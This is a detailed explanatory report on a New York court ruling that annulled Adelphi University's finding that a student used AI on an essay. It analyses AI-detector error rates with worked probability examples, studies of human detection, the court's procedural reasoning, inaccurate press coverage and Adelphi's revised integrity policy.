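In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Neither detector flagged any of the originals from the earlier period. The detectors were picking up real traces of AI in the wording, but a person had done the research and written the first version.

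They also found that abstracts with more long words and academic vocabulary tended to score higher, and that the rates varied by subject. Among the unmodified abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 27% in theology and 2% in chemistry. Newby's essay was about Christianity and Islam, but this gap does not show that detectors wrongly flag writing on religious subjects. Some of those recent authors may have used AI, and neither detector flagged any of the theology abstracts from before ChatGPT.

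### From a flag to a probability

Even with a reliable false positive rate, a professor cannot work out how likely it is that a flagged student used AI without also knowing how many students use it. A rate of 1% means that the software flags one in a hundred essays written by humans. The share of flagged essays that were written by humans can be higher or lower, because it depends on how common AI use is.

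Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, and a detector catches 85% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the 900 human essays. It would flag 85 AI essays and 9 human ones, so a flagged essay would have about a 90% chance of being AI-written. If the false positive rate were 4%, the detector would flag 36 human essays, about 30% of all its flags.

The answer changes just as much with the share of students who use AI:

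| Share of essays AI wrote (assumed) | False positive rate (assumed) | Correct flags per 1,000 essays | False flags per 1,000 essays | Chance that a flagged essay is AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 17 | 10 | 63% |
| 10% | 1% | 85 | 9 | 90% |
| 10% | 4% | 85 | 36 | 70% |
| 50% | 1% | 425 | 5 | 99% |

The last row is plausible. Isley and colleagues found that 56% of applicants in 2025 submitted at least one essay that AI had probably written, although the program forbade it. Nobody has published such a figure for Oelze's class in 2024.

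A professor can also start from a higher figure if he already has good reason to suspect the student. Oelze had doubts about Newby before he ran the check. But if he suspected the essay because it was smooth and formal, and the software flagged it for the same qualities, he would be counting one piece of evidence twice.

### When other detectors disagree

Two contrary results, like those Newby's parents obtained, would lower the probability of AI use in the 1% case from about 90% to about 49%. This assumes that the two additional detectors each clear 95% of human texts and 30% of AI texts, and that all three detectors err independently. Of the 94 flagged essays, both new detectors would then clear about 8 of the 9 human essays (9 × 0.95 × 0.95) and about 8 of the 85 AI essays (85 × 0.30 × 0.30).

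That calculation assumes the detectors are independent, which is doubtful because developers train them on similar material to recognize similar patterns. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram's and GPTZero's scores for the same texts had a correlation of a little over 0.7, and that both tended to be higher for texts with more long words. Some of that agreement arose because both detectors were right, but the link between long words and higher scores on both suggests that they may also make some of the same mistakes.

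Shared mistakes can raise or lower the probability of AI use. If the two new detectors always agree, the second result adds nothing to the first, and the probability is about 75%. If the new detectors tend to wrongly flag the same human essays as Turnitin, both might clear only 4 of the 9 human essays, which gives about 66%. But the AI essays that Turnitin catches may also be the easiest to detect. If both new detectors cleared only 3 of those 85, the probability would drop to about 27%.

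The number of detectors a student tried also matters. With the same assumed rates and independent errors, a student who had used AI and tried five detectors would have a 47% chance of finding at least two that cleared his essay, while an innocent student would almost certainly find two. If everyone tried five and reported the two most favorable results, the probability of AI use would fall only to about 82%.

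None of these figures is the probability that Newby used AI, because nobody knows the true rates for his essay or for the detectors his parents chose. But the example shows that, under reasonable assumptions, two contrary results can turn a strong case into an even one, so a decision-maker should at least have considered those results.

### How well people recognize AI text

Turnitin's *How should I review the AI Writing report?* tells teachers to balance the score against what they know about their students and their students' work. Adelphi stressed Oelze's teaching experience, and researchers have begun to test whether such experience helps teachers recognize AI writing.

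Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid readers to judge whether 300 nonfiction articles were written by people or by AI. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and half were by AI. Five of the readers often used language models for writing and editing, and their majority verdict was wrong about only one article, which was better than most of the detectors in the study.

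Four other readers, who did not use language models for writing, judged 60 articles. They caught 57% of the AI articles but also flagged about half of the human ones, which is little better than guessing. Even so, they rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 on average. One of their mistakes was to treat any fancy or unusual word as a sign of AI, whereas the experts knew which words the models overused.

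Oelze's remark about "apostolic journeys" partly resembles that mistake. He judged the phrase by what he expected of first-year students, which is a more specific test than whether it sounds fancy, but a student writing about early Christianity could have picked it up from a book or a tutor. The five experts' accuracy came from working with AI-generated prose, not from long experience of grading, and it is unclear how much of that work Oelze had done.

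Even the experts were much less reliable individually. One of them wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one batch. Another caught only 5 of the 30 articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, a newer model, and none once the researchers told the model to avoid the usual giveaways. The near-perfect result came from combining the judgments of five people who looked for different things, while Oelze was a single reader.

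University staff have done moderately well in a more realistic setting. Isley and colleagues asked admissions officers to rate how likely it was that AI had written various application essays. The officers scored 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which means they would rate an AI essay as more suspicious than a human one about 70% of the time. The researchers treated GPTZero's classifications as the correct answers, so any errors by GPTZero affect that figure.

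GPTZero also flagged 68% of the essays the officers thought were probably AI-written. But the researchers had chosen a sample in which about half the essays were AI-written. If only one essay in ten were AI-written, readers with the same ability would be right about roughly one in five of the essays they suspected. Such a suspicion is a reason to look further, but it is poor evidence by itself.

Neither study tested readers who knew the writer's earlier work, and that knowledge could make a teacher more accurate than a stranger. If a student writes short, plain sentences by hand in class and then submits a polished, elaborate essay, the difference needs explaining. The comparison is most useful when the teacher has a sample the student certainly wrote alone.

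But a change of style shows only that the student produced the essay differently. Turnitin has a separate product, Authorship, that compares a paper's language and file data with what would be expected of the student. The company says the product can indicate that someone else wrote a paper, but not that AI did. A teacher comparing two essays by eye has the same difficulty, since the student may have used AI, worked much longer than usual, or had a lot of help.

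Most students don't get extensive help from a tutor, so a sudden improvement in their writing does point toward AI or another writer. But Newby had regular tutoring, so Oelze could have learned little from the improvement about whether it came from tutoring, AI or another writer.

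## The lawsuit and the ruling, July 2025 to January 2026

Newby's lawyers filed a petition on 18 July 2025 asking the court to annul the finding, expunge the related records, rescind the penalty, declare Adelphi's actions arbitrary and capricious, and order the university to repay his tuition and fees with related costs. According to Newsday, he also wanted compensation for the harm he said the finding had caused. His mother put the first year's tuition at about $49,000.

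His lawyers argued that neither the Violation nor the Denial had a rational basis, mainly because they read the Oelze email as the professor withdrawing his own accusation. They also argued that Adelphi had broken its own policies and that Turnitin was "not sufficiently accurate" to support the finding.

Adelphi responded on 29 September by asking Justice Marber to dismiss the case, arguing that "rational evidence" supported the finding. It called Turnitin's detector "reliable, accurate and an important tool" and pointed to Oelze's long experience of grading and his reading of the essay. This defense suited the standard of review, which only required Adelphi to show that its finding was reasonable.

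Adelphi argued that only the Code of Academic Integrity governed a plagiarism charge. The promises Newby accused it of breaking, such as an adviser of his choice, were in the Code of Conduct, so most of his procedural complaints would fail if Adelphi was right.

### The four-month limit

Newby sued too late under the ordinary rule. A petitioner must start an Article 78 case within four months after the decision becomes final and binding. According to a ruling published by the New York State Unified Court System, a decision becomes final and binding once the body that made it has taken a definitive position and the person challenging it has used up any internal remedies. Asking the body to reconsider does not pause the four-month period, even if it agrees to do so.

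The Denial of 7 December 2024 seems final in this sense, because LaCombe told Newby that the report would remain and that he still had to attend the workshop. The four months after that date ended on 7 April 2025, more than three months before Newby filed.

Universities have won cases on the four-month limit. In one case on Justia, the plaintiff alleged discrimination, but the appellate court treated his complaint as a challenge to a university's academic and administrative decision and upheld its dismissal under the limit. Barnard and Columbia also raised the limit in motions to dismiss a petition against them, and the judge treated it as decisive in a ruling published by the New York State Unified Court System.

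Neither Justice Marber nor Newsday mentioned the time limit, so it is unknown whether Adelphi raised it. New York judges do not normally enforce a time limit unless the respondent asks them to, in a motion to dismiss or in an answer, the formal reply to a petition. The only motion Justice Marber described relied on documentary evidence, a separate ground for dismissal. Adelphi may have overlooked the limit, agreed with Newby's lawyers to extend it, or planned to raise it in an answer that it never got to file. If Adelphi had won on the time limit, the case would have ended without a ruling on how the university had treated Newby.

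### Why the motion to dismiss failed

Adelphi made its motion under rule 3211(a)(1) of New York's Civil Practice Law and Rules (CPLR), which lets a judge dismiss a case at the outset based on documents alone. The documents must "utterly" refute the other side's factual allegations and conclusively establish a defense. Judges therefore accept only documents whose contents are "essentially undeniable", such as court records, mortgages, deeds and contracts. Letters, emails and affidavits do not qualify, since they usually give one person's account that others can dispute.

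Adelphi had filed about thirty documents with the court. Justice Marber found that they were mainly internal memos, emails and affirmations (formal written statements similar to affidavits). None of these counted as documentary evidence under the rule, so she denied the motion.

Adelphi had won with a similar motion against Jesse Pittman, the nursing student it dismissed in 2021. The decision, which FindLaw reproduces, shows that Adelphi relied on broader grounds in that case and submitted the administrative record with its affidavits. The Appellate Division, Second Department, treated the motion as an argument about the merits despite its label. Adelphi had held a hearing before dismissing Pittman but held none for Newby, so it had no comparable record to show the judge.

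### A ruling without an answer

In an Article 78 proceeding, a court that denies a motion to dismiss "shall permit the respondent to answer". Justice Marber denied Adelphi's motion and granted Newby's petition in the same decision, without waiting for an answer from Adelphi. She held that the petition and Adelphi's motion papers already contained enough information, and cited the New York Court of Appeals' decision in *Matter of Kickertz v New York Univ* (2015).

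New York University had expelled Katie Kickertz from its dental college for academic misconduct. The trial judge dismissed her petition, but the Appellate Division reinstated it and ruled in her favor without letting the university answer. The Court of Appeals held that the university should have had the chance to answer. It said a court may rule without an answer if the papers make clear that the facts are undisputed and that no prejudice will result. But the parties disagreed about whether the university had substantially followed its disciplinary procedures, so the Court of Appeals sent the case back to let the university answer.

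Justice Marber thus took the exception from a case in which the court had refused to apply it. Other courts have also been strict about the exception. In a decision published by the New York State Unified Court System, the Court of Appeals held that a trial judge should not have decided the merits of a dispute over a Manhattan church's water charges without an answer. The Appellate Division, Fourth Department, reached a similar result in a case summarized by the New York Appellate Digest (2021), after a trial judge denied a motion to dismiss and granted the petition without warning the parties.

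The Second Department also decided *Pittman* without an answer from Adelphi, but Adelphi won that case. The right to answer protects the university, so a judge needs to be more certain that it has nothing to add before ruling against it without an answer.

The parties disagreed about whether Newby had used AI and whether he had admitted using Grammarly. Justice Marber could leave those disputes aside if her reasons did not depend on them. Documents recorded the text of the Oelze email and LaCombe's role in the appeal. However, Adelphi might have used an answer to explain what Oelze had meant, or what the faculty group had read before LaCombe issued the Denial. Adelphi had already had the chance to include such evidence in its motion papers, and some of it may be there, but Justice Marber did not discuss it.

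### Which code governed the case

Three of the four reasons for the ruling concern procedure, and two of those depend on the Code of Conduct. Justice Marber held that this code applied alongside the Code of Academic Integrity because it "equally applies to allegations of plagiarism" and has no exception for conduct that the other code covers.

The code's text gives Newby considerable support. It lists "academic misconduct matters" among the situations it covers and plagiarism among the behavior it prohibits. A later passage provides that a hearing board will hear "all cases of academic integrity". Read literally, that would have entitled her to a board of at least two professors and a student, with no professor from Oelze's department.

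Adelphi's best argument came from the same code, which left first violations to the reporting professor. The Student Bill of Rights covers matters "investigated and resolved through the student conduct process". Adelphi could argue that LaCombe and Oelze had handled Newby's case outside that process, so the rights did not apply. Justice Marber quoted that phrase from the Bill but did not explain how Newby's case fell within it.

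One possible reply is that the rule giving first violations to the professor is part of the Code of Conduct, so a professor who resolves a case under that rule is arguably carrying out one of the code's procedures. The Bill of Rights also applies beyond the sexual misconduct cases that many of its provisions address. Adelphi University's *Hearing Board and Faculty Advocate Training* (2025) describes it as "applicable to all conduct incidents" and explains that the conduct office handles both academic and non-academic violations.

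Neither reading is absurd, which should have helped Adelphi, because courts tend to accept a university's reasonable interpretation of its own rules. But students have to be able to tell from the rules what protections they have, and someone accused of plagiarism would naturally look at a code that lists plagiarism as an offense.

Adelphi has since clarified which procedure applies. Under a policy that took effect in May 2026, an accusation that could lead to suspension or expulsion goes to the conduct office, where the student has the rights in the Code of Conduct. The reporting professor handles every other case under the academic integrity policy, which has its own list of rights. Adelphi University's *Referred and Non-Referred Academic Integrity Violation Reports* (2026) lists a largely AI-generated written assignment worth at least 10% of the course grade as an example of a severe violation.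 If Newby's essay counted for that much of his grade, the same accusation could now go to the conduct office even as a first offense.

### The Oelze email

Justice Marber's first reason was the Oelze email, which she thought at least weakened the "strength and substance" of the accusation in the Violation. She noted that the Violation was the basis for both the Determination and the Denial. She therefore found the Violation and the Denial "without valid basis and devoid of reason". This reasoning did not depend on either code. She did not go as far as Newby's lawyers, who had called the email a disavowal.

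The email can be read as doubt about the accusation, since Oelze was helping Newby contest it. His later message about professors struggling to recognize AI use, which Justice Marber did not cite, supports this reading.

The email can also be read as surprise at the procedure. The law firm LCW reads it this way, and says it shows that Oelze believed the integrity office would evaluate the matter independently. He could have wanted someone to check his accusation while still believing it.

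Oelze's statements to the court fit this second reading better. Even if he had meant to withdraw the accusation in December, he defended it again the following year, after Newby sued. He still described the essay as too advanced for a first-year student and maintained that Newby had acknowledged using Grammarly.

Even if Oelze did have doubts, the essay's Turnitin score was still 100%, and the essay still strayed from the assignment. Most importantly, the charge specifically concerned Grammarly, and Oelze had reported that Newby admitted using it. Newby denied this, but under the ordinary standard of review a university may decide which of two people to believe. Justice Marber did not explain why this evidence, taken together, could not rationally support a finding.

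The timing is also a problem, because Oelze filed the Violation on 20 November and wrote the email two weeks later, on 4 December. The email may show that his accusation was mistaken, but it can hardly show that it was irrational when he made it. The email bears more directly on the Denial, which came three days later, but it is unclear whether LaCombe had seen it by then. Newby's appeal mentioned that Oelze had contacted him and tried to help, but neither Justice Marber nor Newsday reported that Newby had forwarded the email.

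The email is better evidence of a different flaw, that Oelze and LaCombe had each attributed the decision to the other. If Oelze had only reported a suspicion, Adelphi had penalized Newby based on a finding that nobody had made. Such a decision lacks a rational basis even if the suspicion was reasonable. This reasoning would justify annulling the Determination, and the Denial too unless the faculty group had weighed the evidence for itself. But it would leave open whether Newby had used AI, so the natural next step would be for someone at Adelphi to decide that. Justice Marber instead found fault with the accusation itself.

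### No adviser of choice

Justice Marber found that Adelphi had not given Newby the chance to discuss the Violation with an adviser of his choice, which the Student Bill of Rights promised. Newby had raised this in his appeal, so LaCombe knew about it before he issued the Denial.

Adelphi could argue that nobody had stopped Newby from getting advice. He answered the Violation in writing, and his parents had helped by running the essay through two detectors. The code also barred the staff and faculty whom Adelphi trained as advisers from presenting information for a student, though they could confer with him. Under another clause, which Justice Marber did not mention, "harmless deviations" from the procedure did not invalidate a decision.

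The lack of an adviser seems to have hurt Newby, though. He was in his first semester and had disorders affecting how he processed language. The code requires the conduct office to include contact details for advisers and a copy of the code when it notifies a student of a possible violation. An experienced adviser would probably have told him to send LaCombe his notes, his drafts and a statement from the Bridges tutor, which could have been better evidence than the two detectors' scores.

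This reason for the ruling holds only if the Code of Conduct applied, in which case the breach is fairly clear.

### The contrary detector scores

The Code of Conduct also gave students a "meaningful opportunity to be heard" and required findings to rest on a preponderance of the information, meaning that the violation was more likely than not. Justice Marber held that LaCombe did not meet these requirements because he "failed to even consider" the two detector results in Newby's favor when he issued the Denial.

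A university may consider such results and decide that they prove little. Adelphi takes roughly that position in its current guidance, where it tells faculty to use only Turnitin's detector and warns that even a Turnitin score of 0% "is not proof of originality". Justice Marber objected that LaCombe had not considered the results at all. If he had written that he trusted Turnitin more than two separate checks by the student's parents, she would have had little reason to interfere.

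It is less clear how she knew that. The passages she quoted from the Denial do not mention the two scores, but a short email can leave out something its author has read. However, the faculty group's conclusion, as LaCombe reported it, concerned only Oelze's side of the case. The group would also have had to weigh Newby's evidence to decide whether a violation was more likely than not.

The code's wording is also a problem, because it says the standard of proof is for a "conduct officer or hearing body" to apply, and LaCombe was neither, at least by Adelphi's account of which process he was using. But the need to consider an accused student's evidence does not depend entirely on that wording. A decision-maker who ignores the main evidence on one side may also be acting without regard to the facts, which is part of the definition of arbitrary and capricious.

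### One officer for the decision and the appeal

Justice Marber's last reason was that LaCombe had both issued the Determination and handled the appeal against it. Marber had raised this point at oral argument. The Code of Academic Integrity allows students to appeal, and she thought an appeal to the same person would make the word "appeal" meaningless. Adelphi could not avoid this criticism by arguing that the Code of Conduct did not apply, because the right to appeal came from the Code of Academic Integrity, which Adelphi was relying on.

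Her reasoning leaves out the faculty group that LaCombe mentioned in the Denial. If that group was independent and decided the appeal, LaCombe's role was closer to handling the paperwork than to judging his own case. Adelphi could also argue that LaCombe had not made the original decision, since the Determination named Oelze as the person who found Newby responsible.

That defense creates another problem for Adelphi. If Oelze made the original decision, he judged his own accusation, apparently without knowing it. If LaCombe made it, he took part in reviewing his own decision. In either case, only the faculty group could have judged the case independently, and the public record does not show that it considered Newby's side.

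A narrower objection is that Justice Marber inferred from the word "appeal" that a different person had to hear it, without citing a rule that required this. The inference is sensible, and LCW similarly advises private schools to have someone with no part in the original decision hear the appeal. But another New York judge had treated the issue more cautiously five months earlier.

That judge was Justice Nicholas Moyne, in *Otero v Pace Univ* (2025). Sarah Otero, a doctoral student at Pace University, alleged that some members of her appeal committee had also sat on the committee that recommended her dismissal. Pace replied that its manual did not forbid this. Justice Moyne wrote that the appearance of partiality "could be a factor" in judging whether the process was fair, and told Pace to review the committee's membership.

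### If Adelphi had handled the appeal differently

If LaCombe had passed the appeal to an officer with no earlier part in the case, and that officer had explained why the two scores of 0% did not change the outcome, Justice Marber's objections about the contrary scores and the shared role would not have applied. The objections based on the Oelze email and the missing adviser would have remained, and either would have been enough to annul the finding if it held up.

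An independent appeal would also have weakened the argument based on the email. The officer could have asked Oelze whether he still believed the accusation. If Oelze did, and the officer then weighed all the evidence, the final decision would not have depended on a report that its author seemed to doubt. Newby's case would then have rested largely on his right to an adviser, which depended on the disputed question of which code applied.

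### The orders

Justice Marber granted the petition and denied Adelphi's motion to dismiss. She annulled the Violation and the Denial, directed Adelphi to expunge Newby's academic record "with respect to the Violation", and rescinded any penalty connected with it. In the final order, she also denied "all applications not specifically addressed", which covers Newby's request for his tuition and fees, but she did not explain why she refused that request.

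The orders do not list the Determination among the documents annulled, but without the Violation or the penalty, nothing in it is left to enforce. The orders also do not mention the zero that Oelze gave the essay on 17 November, three days before he filed the Violation. According to Justice Marber's summary of the petition, Newby had not asked the court to change the grade.

The court did not give Adelphi a chance to decide the case again, which is the ruling's main difference from *Otero*. Pace had dismissed Otero from its doctoral program in clinical psychology over an earlier incident on social media and an unauthorized Zoom session during a final exam. She admitted communicating during the exam but refused to sign a form stating that she had "colluded to cheat". Under Pace's Academic Integrity Code, her refusal should have sent the matter to a committee that could hear evidence and witnesses.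 Before that happened, her department's faculty voted to dismiss her under a separate program manual.

Pace, like Adelphi, argued that it could rely on one set of rules and not the other. Justice Moyne disagreed, but on 18 August 2025 he returned the case to Pace instead of clearing Otero. He told the university to complete or clearly resolve the process under its integrity code, including her claim to a hearing, and to reassess all its reasons for dismissing her. It also had to consider how far the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and its aftermath had affected her, since she had relatives near the Gaza border. He wrote that his order "does not dictate a specific outcome".

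Differences between the two students' situations help explain the remedies. Otero had admitted the basic conduct, so Pace still had to decide how to classify it and what penalty to impose. Newby denied everything, and Justice Marber had found that the accusation had no valid basis, so Adelphi had nothing to reconsider. A new proceeding over a three-hour workshop, more than a year later, would also have been excessive.

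Justice Marber's choice of remedy therefore depended heavily on how she interpreted the Oelze email. A university can remedy the lack of an adviser, unread evidence and a flawed appeal by starting the process again, and courts often require it to do so, as the Court of Appeals did in *Tedeschi*. If she had relied only on those failures, sending the case back to Adelphi would have been the more usual result.

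### Questions the judge did not decide

Justice Marber did not find that Newby wrote the essay himself. She also did not decide what he had told Oelze about Grammarly, although that conversation was the most direct evidence on the charge.

She also did not rule on Turnitin's accuracy, though both sides had argued about it. She reported the score of 100% without assessing how reliable it was, and she did not compare Turnitin with the two detectors that had cleared the essay. She faulted LaCombe for ignoring those detectors' results, but that does not mean they were correct. Her decision does not prevent a professor from using an AI detector or a university from relying on one as part of its evidence.

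According to News 12, the lawsuit had accused Adelphi of using Newby's disabilities against him and of failing to consider how they might have shaped the essay's style. Justice Marber noted Newby's autism diagnosis and his place in the Bridges program as background, but did not decide whether Adelphi had discriminated against him or should have adapted its procedure to his needs.

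## How the ruling was reported and what followed at Adelphi

Justice Marber did not decide whether Newby wrote the essay himself, but several news outlets reported that she had. CBS News wrote that he "was able to prove it was all his work", with help from the university's tutors. Kovac (2026), in *Judge exonerates Adelphi student previously accused of plagiarism by professor*, used the word "exonerated". LongIsland.com's *Autistic Adelphi University Student Accused By Professor of Using AI to Cheat* used the same word and dated the ruling a day late.

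Newby told Newsday that it felt incredible "to finally have my name cleared". His name is cleared in the sense that Adelphi can no longer hold the accusation against him. But he did not have to prove authorship to win, and Justice Marber heard no tutors or other witnesses. She called the Violation and the Denial "without valid basis and devoid of reason", but an accusation without a valid basis can still be true. She uses the words "human written" in her ruling only to describe the results from the two detectors his parents used.

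A student who relies on CBS's version might expect a judge to examine his drafts, question his tutors and declare him innocent. It is also unfair to Oelze, since no court has found that he accused an innocent student.

Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* wrongly reported, citing Newsday, that the judge had found the allegations "completely false". Newsday had attributed those words to Newby, who used them in his written objections in November 2024. EdScoop's *Student accused of AI plagiarism wins lawsuit against Adelphi University* also attributed them correctly.

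Justice Marber is a state judge, and she applied New York's rules for reviewing private universities. Resource Assistance USA's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026), which appears to copy an item from the trade publication Inside Higher Ed, wrongly attributes the ruling to a "federal judge". It is unclear whether Inside Higher Ed made that mistake or later corrected it. The error could lead readers to think the ruling gives students across the country new rights, because students who sue universities in federal court often rely on the Constitution or federal civil rights laws.

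The law firm Steptoe, which advises universities, made two mistakes that matter more to its readers. It wrote that Adelphi found Newby responsible "following a misconduct hearing", but Justice Marber described only a meeting between Newby and Oelze and an exchange of documents. A university lawyer who believed Steptoe might conclude that a hearing had not protected Adelphi. Adelphi did hold a hearing for Jesse Pittman, the nursing student, and won that case.

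Steptoe also reported that the court denied Adelphi's motion to dismiss, but did not mention that it granted Newby's petition. A lawsuit normally continues after such a denial, and the university can still defend its decision, but here the same order ended the case in Newby's favor.

Steptoe cites the case as a warning against relying too heavily on AI detectors. That is sensible advice, but Justice Marber objected that LaCombe had ignored the results of two detectors other than Turnitin. She did not find that Adelphi had given Turnitin too much weight. Steptoe also leaves out the Oelze email, which was Marber's first reason for annulling the finding.

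### How commentators interpreted the ruling

Newby's lawyer, Mark Lesko, told CBS News that the opinion was "really groundbreaking." He told Newsday that colleges, including Adelphi, should rewrite their AI rules and guarantee due process to the students they accuse.

The result was unusual, because New York courts rarely overturn a university's finding and, when they do, often send the case back. But Justice Marber asked the same two questions that New York judges have asked about private universities for years, and the duty to follow published rules goes back to *Tedeschi* in 1980. She set no rule about AI or about how much proof an accusation of using it requires. The due process Lesko refers to came from promises in Adelphi's own codes, so a student at a private college that promised less could not rely on the ruling to demand as much.

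Jonathan Bailey, in Plagiarism Today, agrees that the case is groundbreaking but explains it differently. He argues that judges usually let universities decide what counts as a violation, but that this judge intervened because the dispute was over a question of fact. Both sides, he writes, agreed that generating a paper with AI would be a violation and disagreed only about whether Newby had done it.

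The ruling does not support this explanation. The parties disputed whether Newby used AI, so if the outcome had depended on that question, Justice Marber could not properly have ruled without Adelphi filing an answer. Courts also defer to universities on questions of fact as well as on standards.

It is also not clear that the two sides agreed about the standard. Oelze reported that Newby had admitted using Grammarly. Whether that broke the rules would depend on what he had used it for. Bailey is more persuasive when he criticizes Adelphi for leaving evidence unexamined, since that was one of Justice Marber's reasons. Bailey does not discuss the missing adviser or LaCombe's part in the appeal.

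LCW, a law firm writing for private schools in California, sees the main lesson as being that someone who was not involved in the original decision should hear the appeal. This is closer to what Justice Marber wrote, but it reflects only the last of her four reasons, which depended on Adelphi's own promise of an appeal. A school that promised no appeal would not have broken its rules in this way, though it would still need a rational basis for its finding.

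LCW's summary also links Justice Marber's phrase "without valid basis and devoid of reason" partly to the contrary detector results. She based that conclusion on the Oelze email alone, and considered the detector results later, in finding that Newby had not received the hearing that the Code of Conduct promised.

### The ruling's legal force

New York's Law Reporting Bureau published the opinion online. According to a note at the top of the ruling by the New York Supreme Court, Nassau County, it will also appear in the printed Official Reports. Many trial-court rulings do not. According to a similar note, the ruling by Weinmann (2025) in *Rivera v State Univ. of N.Y. at Buffalo*, another Article 78 case against a university, will not be printed there. Printing makes a ruling easier to find and may suggest that the editors thought it useful, but it does not make the ruling binding on other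 judges.

The Appellate Division, Second Department, whose decisions bind trial judges in Nassau County, ruled for Adelphi in *Pittman* six months before Newby won. The two results are compatible, because Adelphi had largely followed its Code of Conduct in Pittman's case. But if the two decisions conflict on a point in a future student's case, the trial judge must follow *Pittman*.

Another judge is most likely to find *Newby* persuasive on the appeal and the ignored evidence, because other universities may well make the same mistakes. The reasoning about the email will be harder to reuse, since few professors email a student they have accused to suggest how to contest the finding. No later decision was known to cite the case by early December 2026.

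It is also not known whether Adelphi appealed. A university spokeswoman told Newsday in February that Adelphi was "evaluating the court's decision and will proceed accordingly". She declined to discuss the case further, as did LaCombe, and Oelze did not respond. No appeal had been reported by early December, but the press may not cover a notice of appeal, so only the court's records could rule one out. In New York, the losing side normally has 30 days to file the notice after the winner formally serves the judgment. If Newby's lawyers served it promptly, the deadline passed in the spring.

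Adelphi had reasonable grounds for an appeal, particularly that Justice Marber had ruled without waiting for its answer. But if the Second Department had agreed with her, its decision would have bound trial judges throughout the department, and Adelphi would have spent more money defending a sanction of a three-hour workshop.

### Newby's return and the cost of the case

Newby was 20 and a second-year history major at Adelphi when the ruling became public. He told CBS News that he was "a happy boy again".

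His mother told Newsday that the family had spent six figures on legal costs, which EdScoop reported as more than $100,000. That is more than twice the $49,000 she gave as his first year's tuition. Justice Marber awarded no money, so the family seems to have paid all of it. The family has not published a breakdown, and Adelphi's legal costs are unknown.

Bailey points out that most students could not afford such a challenge to a relatively minor accusation. Few would spend that much to avoid a workshop, so courts will rarely review the quick procedures that universities use for first offenses. Those procedures matter most if a student is accused again, and the Newbys sued because of that possibility. Lesko told Newsday that many parents had contacted his firm about similar problems, but he did not say how many had sued.

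### Adelphi's new procedure

Adelphi last revised its academic integrity policy on 1 March 2026, about a month after the ruling, and the Faculty Senate approved it on 4 May. The approval was provisional and runs only to the end of the fall 2026 semester, according to the university's invitation to a September workshop about the policy.

The invitation said the reasons for the change would be explained but did not give them, and the policy does not mention Newby. The timing suggests a connection with his case, but the lawsuit had been pending since July 2025, so work on the policy may have begun before the ruling. Adelphi was also introducing new software for reporting violations.

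In cases that could not lead to suspension or expulsion, the new procedure works as follows:

1. The professor files a report, and the Academic Integrity Officer checks that it meets the university's guidelines.
2. The student receives the professor's account and supporting evidence, and has five business days to respond in writing. The professor must also try to arrange a meeting.
3. The professor considers the student's response and evidence, then decides whether a violation is more likely than not.
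4. The student may request an appeal. If the request qualifies, it goes to a panel of three, made up of a committee member, a student and one of the faculty advocates who advise accused students.

The professor cannot post a grade for the assignment until the case and any appeal are over. Oelze had given Newby a zero before filing the Violation.

The procedure prevents the kind of confusion that arose over who had found Newby responsible. Under the policy, the Integrity Officer "plays no role whatsoever in deciding responsibility", and the professor must complete a decision form, so the professor cannot assume that someone else will decide. But the professor who makes the accusation also judges it. Adelphi's earlier code already left first violations to the reporting professor, so the university has clarified that arrangement without changing it.

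An accused student can now have a faculty advocate's help throughout the process, and the first notice must explain the advocate's role. Adelphi's provost appoints the advocates, so the student can't choose his own. When a case could end in suspension or expulsion, Adelphi University's Code of Conduct of August 2026 still allows the student an adviser of his choice as well. A footnote states that Adelphi is "contractually obligated" to follow the code, which would help a student who later sued over a breach of it.

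The new panel addresses Justice Marber's objection that LaCombe had both issued the Determination and handled the appeal. Its members cannot have been substantively involved in the case, and they must decide by majority vote and give reasons. LaCombe was still the Integrity Officer in the autumn of 2026, according to Adelphi's web page on academic integrity. In that role he can reject an appeal request that is late, names no permitted ground or lacks supporting information, and he decides whether a procedural error was substantive or minor.

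A student can appeal only on the grounds of a serious procedural error, bias by the professor, a grade penalty out of proportion to the violation, or new information. A student cannot appeal simply because the professor weighed the evidence badly. If Newby's case arose today and Oelze considered the two scores of 0% but still found him responsible, Newby would have trouble getting a panel to hear his main complaint, that he had not plagiarized.

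He also could not save evidence for the appeal. Information available earlier does not count as new, so he would need to submit his notebooks and a statement from his tutor within the first five business days. If the panel agreed there was a procedural error, it would send the case back to the same professor. He could not appeal the workshop, because the web page excludes educational penalties. The page also gives students three business days to appeal, while the policy gives them five. A student who missed the shorter deadline could reasonably rely on the longer one, and Adelphi has lost one case involving a disagreement over which of its documents applied.

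Adelphi still allows professors to use Turnitin's AI detector, but not as the only evidence, and tells them never to report in bulk all students who score above some percentage. It advises them to explain their suspicions with details such as advanced terminology, inconsistent style or references the student has probably not read. Oelze's report contained much the same details. He could probably file a similar report today, but he would have to consider Newby's response before deciding.

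A student accused a second time is now more likely to have fuller protections, but also faces a greater risk. Under Adelphi's guidelines of August 2026, a student found responsible once and then reported for similar misconduct goes to the conduct office. There he has the rights in the Code of Conduct, but he can be suspended or expelled. Lying during the first case can count against him when the university decides whether he has shown a pattern of misconduct, which could hurt an innocent student whose denial the first professor did not believe. Because the court ordered Adelphi to expunge the Violation, any new accusation against Newby should count as his first.

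## How other courts have treated AI cheating accusations, 2024 to 2026

Newby is the only clear winner among the six American lawsuits in the *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026), published by GradPilot, a company that helps students write essays. The other five cases reached federal court. An Article 78 petitioner such as Newby can win by showing that a university broke its own rules. In federal court, a student at a public institution usually has to show that officials violated the Constitution or a civil rights law, and a breach of the institution's own rules does not by itself prove either.

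In four of the five cases, the student's side also asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order granting temporary relief before the judge decides the case. Judges refused all four requests.

### Harris v. Adams: invented books and an admission

In December 2023 Hingham High School, a public school in Massachusetts, found that a student had used AI for a history project. He is identified as RNH in the court papers because he was a minor. He and a classmate were making a short documentary about the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar. When they submitted a draft script through Turnitin, it flagged parts as AI-generated.

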